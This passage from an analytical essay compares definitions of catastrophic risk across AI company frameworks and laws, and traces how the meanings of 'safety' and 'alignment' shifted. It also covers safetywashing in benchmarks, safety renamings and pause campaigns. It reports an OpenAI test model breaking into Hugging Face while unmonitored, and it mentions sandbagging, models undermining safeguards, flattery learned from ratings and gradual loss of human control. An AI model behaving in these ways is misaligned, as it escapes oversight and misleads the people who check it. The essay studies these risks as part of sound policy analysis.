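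The European Union uses the term "systemic risk". METR's (2025) template for companies that want to follow the EU's code of practice describes systemic risks as ones that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights, among other things. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

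OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet California and EU requirements. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses in a single incident. OpenAI calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but says that framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The threshold OpenAI set for itself in the Preparedness Framework is at least 200 times the legal one in money and at least 40 times in lives.

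### A cyberattack that costs $2 billion

In a hypothetical attack, a criminal gang uses an AI model to write a worm that shuts down factories and payment systems for a week. The attack costs businesses $2 billion and kills nobody.

The loss isn't severe harm under OpenAI's voluntary framework, because it is about a hundredth of the smallest sum that could count as "hundreds of billions". But the model could still trigger OpenAI's safeguards. The company uses its definition of severe harm to choose which kinds of danger to track, then judges each model by what it can do. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, regardless of the losses from any particular attack.

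Anthropic and OpenAI both claim to manage catastrophic risk, but they disagree about whether cyberattacks deserve a threshold. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Cybersecurity is one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in that category.

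Under California's law, whether the attack counts depends on who ran it. If the gang planned and directed it, using the model as an assistant, the law's definition probably doesn't apply, because people were supervising. If the gang gave a one-line order and an AI agent did the rest, the definition could apply. A court might also have to decide whether lost sales are a loss of property. If the gang instead robbed 40 companies of $50 million each over a year, the total would still be $2 billion, but it might not include a single incident big enough to count.

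### A loss of control with no incident

In one scenario, companies and governments spend fifteen years handing decisions to AI systems. They start with hiring and lending, then let the systems run power grids, plan budgets and design the next generation of AI. Each step is sensible because the systems are cheaper and usually better. Eventually nobody understands them well enough to take the decisions back. People have lost control even though no model escaped, and nobody can say exactly when it happened.

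If the change were permanent, many people in the AI safety movement would call it an existential catastrophe. It is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because it did not arise from a single incident.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". A gradual but permanent loss of human control would meet the last criterion, because it is irremediable. It would more likely fail the severity test, because OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and money. It might also fail the measurability test, since no test of a single model can show how much a society depends on AI models as a whole. OpenAI does mention human control in its category for AI self-improvement, but the danger there is research that speeds up too quickly for anyone to oversee.

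The example fits Anthropic's broad definition of catastrophic risk but not its thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe, and no AI system in the example sabotages anything. OpenAI's legal framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which seems closer to the example. But the framework's tiers describe how well a single model can work alone and evade monitoring, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

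| Definition | Minimum harm | $2 billion cyberattack | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk (2023) | Human extinction | No | Only if it ends in extinction |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or many people severely harmed or killed; includes existential risk | No | Yes, if permanent |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands of people dead or gravely injured | No | Only if it also causes harm on that scale |
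| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No figure; existential threats or destabilized global systems | No | Yes |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property, in one incident | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | No |
| EU code of practice (2025) | No figure; large-scale harm | Probably | Possibly |
| OpenAI, legal framework (2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Yes | Possibly |

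The numerical definitions covered sudden disasters more easily than slow ones. Legislators had good reason to ask for an incident, a date and an amount of damage if they wanted a rule that courts could apply. But the loss of human control, one of the AI safety movement's original worries, may involve none of these.

### How the list of dangers changed

OpenAI changed its list of dangers more than its definition. In the table, "tracked" means that OpenAI tests models for the danger and has set thresholds at which it requires safeguards. "Research" means that it studies the danger but hasn't set such thresholds.

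| Danger | December 2023 | April 2025 | Legal framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Covered |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed | Covered as "harmful manipulation" |
| AI that improves itself | Tracked as part of "model autonomy" | Tracked separately | Covered as part of "loss of control" |
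| AI that copies itself and survives on its own | Tracked as part of "model autonomy" | Research | Partly covered as "loss of control" |

OpenAI announced the 2025 version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company said it moved nuclear weapons to a research category because building them requires fissile material and classified knowledge, and because nobody can fully study the threat outside a classified setting. It made self-improvement a separate category because, in its view, a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI abilities could be irreversible. It thought the dangers of self-copying AI were not yet well enough understood for tracking.

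Removing persuasion was the most controversial change. In 2023 OpenAI had graded persuasive ability on a four-level scale. A model at the lowest level was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one at the medium level matched a typical op-ed. A model at the highest level, "critical", could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI wrote that such a model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

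In 2025 OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its rules for how models behave, and its investigations of influence operations. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This slightly overstates OpenAI's position, because the company still treated manipulation as a problem for its other policies to address.

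The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but said that this doesn't "get OpenAI off the hook", and pointed back to the critical level from 2023. A weapon for controlling nation-states would seem to be a clear case of severe harm, but OpenAI probably leaves it out because of how it defines the term. A stolen election can matter a great deal without killing anyone or destroying hundreds of billions of dollars, so it may not meet the definition.

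The 2025 framework also added new dangers to those OpenAI studied. These included "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use, and models undermining the safeguards placed on them. In 2023, OpenAI had included tests for deception in its persuasion category. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" but still "totally inadequate" on misalignment. One improvement it cited was that OpenAI now considered what a misaligned model might do inside the company.

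Anthropic has narrowed one category too. Its 2025 policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while its current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. In May 2026, it also rewrote its threshold for new weapons. The February version covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new version includes damage comparable to the pandemic's, but depends on whether a model could replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model may need more skill to reach this threshold than the earlier one. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about.

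### Maynard's orphan risks

In May 2026, OpenAI returned persuasion to its published list of dangers under the name "harmful manipulation". The risk scholar Andrew Maynard uses this as his main example in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Future of Being Human preprint that compares documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He found little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in the intervening year. He argues instead that regulators had begun to influence the list.

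Maynard calls a neglected but important risk an "orphan risk". He argues that four filters determine which dangers survive when companies write their own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He also proposes the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company chooses to manage and the risks regulators choose for it. The companies' documents generally agree about sudden harms that are easy to quantify. They describe manipulation fluently where the law requires it, but most of the frameworks they chose for themselves leave it out. (DeepMind's is an exception, since it added harmful manipulation in 2025.)

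Maynard's evidence is unusually clear because he can compare what one company wrote about the same danger with and without a legal duty to write about it. But such documents show only what a company will promise in public, which may differ from what it does. Maynard accepts that OpenAI's work against manipulation was real after April 2025, but he objects that it had become discretionary, with no published thresholds or dated record of changes that outsiders could check.

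Persuasion also returned only in a limited form. The EU's code led OpenAI to name the danger again, but OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and gives no risk tiers for it, where it once had a four-step scale. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, much as it said in 2025.

Maynard discloses that he produced the first version of the paper in two days with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, then spent three days rewriting it himself. Because the paper makes an argument about Anthropic, readers may want to check it. They can easily confirm at least the changes to OpenAI's list in OpenAI's own documents.

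He proposes defining risk more broadly, as a threat to value. Under that definition, a gradual loss of control would count long before anyone died, because people value being able to make their own decisions. But almost anything can threaten something that somebody values, so a company would still need a way to choose which threats to include.

### An enforceable rule or a checklist

Lower thresholds for catastrophe arguably helped the AI safety movement. A regulator can't do much with a statement about extinction, but it can require a company to explain how it would prevent an incident that kills more than 50 people. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws' final definitions were also stricter than OpenAI's own, at least for sudden harms.

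Specific thresholds can also force a company to say uncomfortable things about its products. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, it was applying a description of dangerous abilities it had already published. If the test had been whether Astra posed a risk of extinction, OpenAI could have denied it much more easily.

The other reading is that the numbers changed the question from whether to build the technology to how to continue building it. The Statement on AI Risk raises the question of whether anyone should build a technology that might kill everyone. A framework divides that danger into abilities and lists the safeguards that each ability requires. Even at the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 rule was to halt development "until" it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The halt could last a long time, but the rule still set a condition for continuing.

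A later account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. A model has to pass a safety review to advance. OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But a process like this examines one model at a time, and nobody in it is responsible for deciding whether frontier AI development as a whole is too dangerous, or whether society has come to depend on too many models, even if each one passed its reviews.

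Wang argues more broadly that terms like "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down debate about what safety should mean. He cites Vice President Kamala Harris, who at the time of the Bletchley summit gave the example of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" No threshold in any of these frameworks would protect that woman. But the debate seems to have continued, since the EU's code of practice included harmful manipulation in July 2025, three months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list.

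Anyone who wanted a rule that testers could apply probably had to move from extinction to numbers, and METR, which came out of the AI safety movement, had itself proposed tying safeguards to particular abilities. Companies had more choice about what to count. OpenAI could have kept existential risk in its definition and said how it would look for forms of it that develop slowly or kill no one, even without a test for them.

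OpenAI's definitions may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company thought its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

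### Kasirzadeh's broader mandate

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University and visiting researcher at Google, thinks the mistake came earlier, when politicians and technology entrepreneurs began to treat AI safety as the prevention of extinction. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that this framing sidelines engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems. It can also persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and lead practical lawmakers to suspect that the risks are science fiction.

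She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to 1 November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way of making systems safer. This supports her claim that the research field is much wider than its public image. It is weaker evidence about the AI safety movement, because much of the movement's debate takes place on forums that a review of journals and conferences would miss.

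Kasirzadeh wants to treat AI as the latest in a line of dangerous technologies, after aircraft, nuclear power and medicines. Her proposals include:

- mandatory security tests and public documentation for AI used where safety or people's rights are at stake
- a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation
- panels of experts from several fields to audit models and check companies' claims
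- public investment in tools that help small developers and regulators inspect AI systems

She argues that people who will never agree on the odds of extinction can still agree that a self-driving car should obey speed limits. Domain experts would also have more reason to join the effort if its leaders recognized their expertise.

One objection is that repairs to today's systems won't work on a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replies that strict aviation rules developed from simple early inspections over decades of learning from failures. This may be too optimistic, because a superintelligent system's failure, unlike a plane crash, might leave no one alive to investigate it. She has a better answer to the objection that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. Such talk can also crowd out other research and erode trust, she says, whereas visible short-term successes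 could help to justify long-term work on existential risk.

The company frameworks already meet part of her demand, since they deal with specific abilities that testers can examine. They are still far from the broad mandate she wants, because the minimum level of harm they set excludes most of what goes wrong with AI today. She also expects measurable standards to reduce "compliance theatre", in which firms write speculative pledges about preventing doomsday. But Maynard's analysis suggests that requiring risks to be measurable is one reason the frameworks leave out risks like manipulation. Her near-miss database might suit such risks better than pre-release testing, because it could collect evidence after people began using a model to influence an election.

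## How companies use "safety" and "alignment"

The labs use "safety" much more loosely than the politicians and entrepreneurs who, Kasirzadeh objects, gave "AI safety" too narrow a meaning. A lab may use the word to mean preventing a pandemic, keeping insults out of a chatbot's answers or stopping a foreign army from stealing its model. The AI safety movement used "alignment" for a narrower and harder problem, how to ensure that a machine smarter than humans keeps working towards human goals. Labs now also use it for teaching a chatbot to follow instructions.

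### Five meanings of "safety"

| Meaning | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | A model helps someone start a pandemic, or people lose control of it |
| Preventing harmful outputs | A chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to hurt himself |
| Protecting the brand | A shop's chatbot swears at a customer, who posts the exchange online |
| Protecting the state | A foreign government steals a model and uses it for cyberattacks |
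| Safety engineering | A system that controls trains fails more often than the public has agreed to tolerate |

One safeguard can serve several of these purposes. A filter that blocks questions about explosives may stop a bomber, keep a curious child safe and protect the company from bad publicity. So when a lab says it spends more on safety than it used to, outsiders can't tell how much of the money goes towards preventing a catastrophe.

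The looseness can be useful. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that lets different groups work together without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the word for concerns ranging from civil rights and lost jobs to biological weapons, so many groups could support it. But a loose word can also hide a choice. Wang's example is the American limits on exports of advanced chips, which are mostly about competition with China. People can also defend the limits as a safety measure because they slow the spread of powerful models, but that defense leaves out the possibility that rivalry with China makes a catastrophe more likely.

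### From superhuman machines to helpful chatbots

People who worry about superhuman machines often compare a misaligned one to a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded. If the machine's instructions leave out something people care about, it may sacrifice that thing completely, and a clever enough machine will find loopholes faster than anyone can close them. Yudkowsky's AI that covers the world in smiley faces is misaligned in this sense.

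Labs needed a version of the problem they could work on with existing models. One common method is to show people two answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred one. Christiano and Amodei were among the researchers who developed this method in 2017, so members of the movement helped create the newer meaning. The training makes a chatbot more polite, more obedient, and less likely to help with crimes.

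*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports one objection to this, that it amounts to "business alignment". Most of the preferences concern paid work such as completing code, summarising documents and editing copy, so a model that gets better at office tasks will also look better aligned.

The labs can reasonably argue that a company that can't get a chatbot to follow simple instructions has little hope of controlling a superhuman system, so solving the easier problem may be a step towards solving the harder one. But success on the easier problem might also be misleading. A popular chatbot's record shows good behaviour under earlier conditions, which is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky warned Amodei about in 2013.

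People's preferences can also conflict with their interests. People like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter them. Such a model is aligned with its users' preferences even though it serves their interests badly.

### Ten years of OpenAI's public writing

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied the words OpenAI used in public between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 454 documents (424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications). They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counting "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one, and totalled the uses of each concept by year. They also used software to find clusters of related phrases, and read the documents that mentioned ethics or had a safety tag.

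The yearly counts below come from the website articles alone.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" words | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| "Risk" | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| "Alignment" | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| "Ethics" words | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used an ethics word, and most of those did so once. The article that used such words most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "Ethics". OpenAI also shortened the tag on its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

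Raw counts rise when a company publishes more, so the increase from 64 to 687 doesn't show that OpenAI cared ten times as much about safety, or even that safety took up a larger share of its writing. Comparing two words from the same year partly avoids this problem. OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as the "safe" words in 2022, but only about once for every 17 of them in 2024. That is a large fall, although one or two long articles could greatly affect a count as small as 57.

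The same comparison weakens Wilfley and colleagues' conclusion that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a language of safety and alignment. OpenAI's website already had 60 "safe" words for every ethics word in 2019, so there was very little ethics vocabulary to absorb. Ethics words were more common in OpenAI's research, where they appeared in 31 of the 180 publications Wilfley's team checked.

Counts also don't show what a word meant. OpenAI used "policy" 143 times in 2017, mostly in the technical sense of the rule an AI system uses to choose its next action. By 2024 it often used the word for usage policies and policy proposals. Someone looking only at the totals might conclude that OpenAI was more interested in government in 2017 than in 2024.

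The phrases around "safety" are more informative. OpenAI's early articles used the phrase "concrete safety problem", and many uses in 2019 came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing AI systems. From 2023 the word appeared with risk, security and committees, and by 2025 with checks and testing. Its use had shifted from research to administration, as one would expect of a company that had begun to sell products and publish safety policies. Wilfley and colleagues go further and find "significant ethics washing", but they studied only OpenAI's language and leave comparing it with the company's conduct to future research.

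### Whether safety tests measure safety

Ren and colleagues looked for safetywashing in test scores. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the Statement on AI Risk. They suspected that many benchmarks (standard tests that give each model a score) went by the name of safety but really measured general ability. They checked this in 2024 as follows:

1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions.
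2. They rescaled the tests to a common average and spread, then calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If B is the table of rescaled scores and v the list of weights, model i's capability score is (Bv)ᵢ. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the models.
3. They arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, and compared the order in which it ranked the models with the order by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

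Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlated with them about as strongly was hard to distinguish from another ability test.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
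| MT-Bench | It gives answers people would prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It doesn't fall back on stereotypes | −37% |
| Three jailbreak tests | It resists tricks for getting round its refusals | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A lab could raise its ETHICS score by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress in safety. The bigger model's answers would probably also be more flattering to users and more accurate about how to make weapons.

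The choice of formula can make the difference. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model's chosen answers, Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

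Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is always 85% sure but is right 95% of the time is less well calibrated, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575. Across the chat models, the correlation between the Brier score and accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure that used only the first part.

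A safety benchmark may track capability because more capable models really are safer in some ways. Ren and colleagues partly accept this, but argue that ordinary progress will then solve the problem, so safety researchers should work on something else. This is good advice for deciding what research to fund, but a hospital choosing a model still needs to know whether it makes mistakes, even if general capability explains the result.

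In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical scores. They reasoned that two tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and capability tests mostly did. But tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content often disagreed with other tests with the same label, and some correlations were negative. Desai and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the tests bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

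They found a clearer fault in how companies use BBQ, a test of bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies that release commercial models often report only BBQ results for bias.

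Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. (If a share p of the records is unsafe, this trick scores 2p/(1 + p), and p was 0.527.)

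A company that publishes one "agent safety" score could change its place in the ranking by choosing another test. In a study by Wang and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. The AgentHarm score does not take into account whether a model refused, so a model too weak to finish a harmful task could look safe. The researchers ran each model only once per benchmark and call their analysis exploratory.

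### Khlaaf and West on safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI labs and AI safety organisations took the word "safety" from engineers who work on reactors, aircraft and weapons, and dropped the standards that came with it. They call this "safety revisionism". Other critics usually accuse companies of taking the word from the AI safety movement.

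An international standard defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Under this definition, nobody can call a system safe until someone has decided how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and West trace the approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life.

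Engineers also set targets for individual systems. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and West find nothing comparable in the labs' policies, and they think other borrowed terms have lost their meaning too:

- **Safety case:** For engineers, this is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a risk limit in a particular use. Google DeepMind's policy instead used a safety case to help set the target.
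- **Red-teaming:** In computer security, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI labs use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

Khlaaf and West are most concerned about armed forces. An official who reads that a lab has prepared a "safety case" may assume that the model has met the standard for other military equipment. Khlaaf and West cite Israel's use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. In a summary of the paper by the AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf is chief AI scientist, she says that a push led mainly by labs and technologists lets people with little public accountability make life-or-death decisions.

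A separate review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), supports the complaint about methods. It compared 210 safety benchmarks with the practices of safety engineering, which considers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Of the benchmarks, 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they set the boundaries between them.

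Yu and colleagues show why a refusal rate alone can mislead. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests in two categories, self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic content (95.1%). The researchers multiplied the share it didn't refuse in each category by how often real users make such requests. They estimated that about 1 query in 100,000 would be a self-harm request that the model answers, compared with about 7 in 100,000 for hateful or toxic requests.

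Khlaaf and West's charge against the movement is weaker. "Safety" is an ordinary English word that never belonged only to engineers, and many people in the movement want the same things Khlaaf and West want. For example, Collman and colleagues and the think tank IAPS also wanted labs to state risk limits as numbers. Khlaaf and West blame "AI safety" groups for using an arms race with China to justify rapid military adoption, citing articles that Amodei and Hendrycks each co-wrote, but this criticism doesn't apply to campaigners who want every lab to stop.

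Khlaaf and West say that engineers can assess safety only for a particular use, and they treat fears about what a model might do by itself as speculation. Both positions are harder to defend now that an OpenAI model has broken into Hugging Face during testing, when it had no public use to assess. But the incident also supports their call for stricter practices, since OpenAI had left the model unmonitored.

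This is closer to what Stratigaki described in the European Union, where officials kept a phrase but used it for a different purpose, than to co-optation in Gamson's or Trumpy's sense. It isn't co-optation in that sense because safety engineers were never a movement that the labs or the AI safety movement had to placate.

### The safety institutes change their names

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future would be won by building, from reliable power plants to chip factories, and not by "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and West point out that safety engineering makes power plants reliable. They think Vance could dismiss "safety" so easily because talk of alignment and hypothetical abilities had separated the word from its older meaning in engineering.

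Days later the British government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, to the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

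The AI safety movement lost less from the British name change than it might seem, because an institute that tests whether models can help with biological weapons does much the same work under either name. People who worry about discrimination lost more, because the government explicitly narrowed the institute's remit. The American change went further, since the new name includes neither "safety" nor "security" and gives innovation and standards equal prominence.

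Both governments dropped the word "safety" within about a year of OpenAI's peak use of it. A lab that had adopted the word only to please officials in Washington would have had good reason to drop it too. But OpenAI used it 322 times in its articles in the first seven months of 2025, a slightly lower monthly rate than in 2024, so any cutback was small.

### OpenAI's mission statement

American non-profits describe their mission in a yearly tax form. In its forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, says only that the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Altman signed it in November 2025, around the time the company finished restructuring as a for-profit business.

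The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* drew attention to the word missing from OpenAI's mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profits, thought the change newsworthy partly because OpenAI faced several lawsuits over the safety of its products. Many of the plaintiffs alleged psychological manipulation, wrongful death or assisted suicide. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all safety language from the statement, raising concerns that it would put profit first.

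The new wording is a smaller change than this suggests. The 2018 Charter stated the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely", and then discussed safety at length. OpenAI may simply have changed the tax form to match the Charter. The other deletion looks more significant. The old sentence said that a need for profit did not constrain OpenAI, which would be hard to repeat now that its investors expect a share of its profits.

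"Safety" also means different things in the lawsuits and in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The plaintiffs are suing over harm to individual users, while the framework deals with harm to thousands of people at once. OpenAI could therefore follow the framework fully and still lose every case.

### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Some people in the AI safety movement decided they needed a term companies wouldn't want to use. Yudkowsky had seen "alignment" replace "Friendly AI", and then watched labs apply "alignment" to polite chatbots. In the early 2020s he and others began to use the joke name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adopted in his newsletter.

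The name "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to co-opt because it includes the outcome that the work is meant to prevent. A lab can call a new model safer and better aligned and mean that it swears less. It could not easily announce progress in notkilleveryoneism without reminding customers that the technology might kill them. For the same reason, legislators are unlikely to use the word in a statute, and officials are unlikely to name an institute after it.

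The name is also narrower than the fear behind it, because it leaves out a permanent loss of human control that kills nobody. Like the Statement on AI Risk, it includes no remedy.

### Who stretched the words

METR specified what a responsible scaling policy had to contain, but nobody did the same for "safety". Amodei and colleagues used the word in 2016 for a robot that breaks a vase, so a company that uses it for a rude chatbot hasn't departed from an original meaning. "Alignment" has changed more, because a model can now score well on alignment just by being useful at work. The older meaning survives in research, often under other names. Ren and colleagues list "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems that people can't fully check, as a field separate from alignment, though they found that scores on its usual benchmarks also correlated with capability.

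A company can use the words "safety" and "alignment" without giving anything up, but some of the work behind them requires a sacrifice. In tests by Desai and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which annoys paying customers. But refusing harmful requests also helps a company avoid scandals and lawsuits, so refusals are weaker evidence that the AI safety movement persuaded it than a delayed release would be.

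Outsiders design many of the benchmarks, but each lab decides which results to publish and what to call them. The designers of BBQ, a bias benchmark, included unambiguous questions as a comparison, not as a test of bias. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind still reported its results on these questions as a safety measure. They concluded that instructions from a benchmark's designers have little effect, and that it is better to design tests on which more capable models don't automatically score higher.

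The movement noticed all this and objected, so Trumpy's last condition for co-optation, that campaigners ignore the gap between words and conduct, isn't met. But Ren and colleagues put only part of the blame on companies. They give three causes of safetywashing: public relations, researchers describing ordinary capability work as safety to win grants, and people's tendency to accept anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research. The movement itself supplies much of that money and reputation.

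## How companies took up the language of slowing down

"Pause" has a narrower meaning than "safety". A lab can call almost anything it does "safety", but it can hardly claim to have paused while it is training a stronger model. In 2023 campaigners asked every lab to pause, and none did. In the summer of 2026 some of the same companies began to argue that AI development should slow down, which they called "pacing".

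### Three demands to stop

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the labs would not agree. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit.

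The letter's signatories attempted what Haack and colleagues call moral entrapment, by trying to hold OpenAI to its own words. A month earlier, the company had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that at some point the most advanced projects might need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. "That point is now," the signatories replied. The attempt failed. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, doubted that a pause could work without governments. Anthropic's first RSP, which included a conditional promise to pause, followed in September. Musk, who had signed the letter, founded a competing lab, xAI, that same year.

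PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt training of the most powerful general systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. No frontier lab took up this demand either.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. All three had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which proposed no remedy.

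### "Pacing the Frontier"

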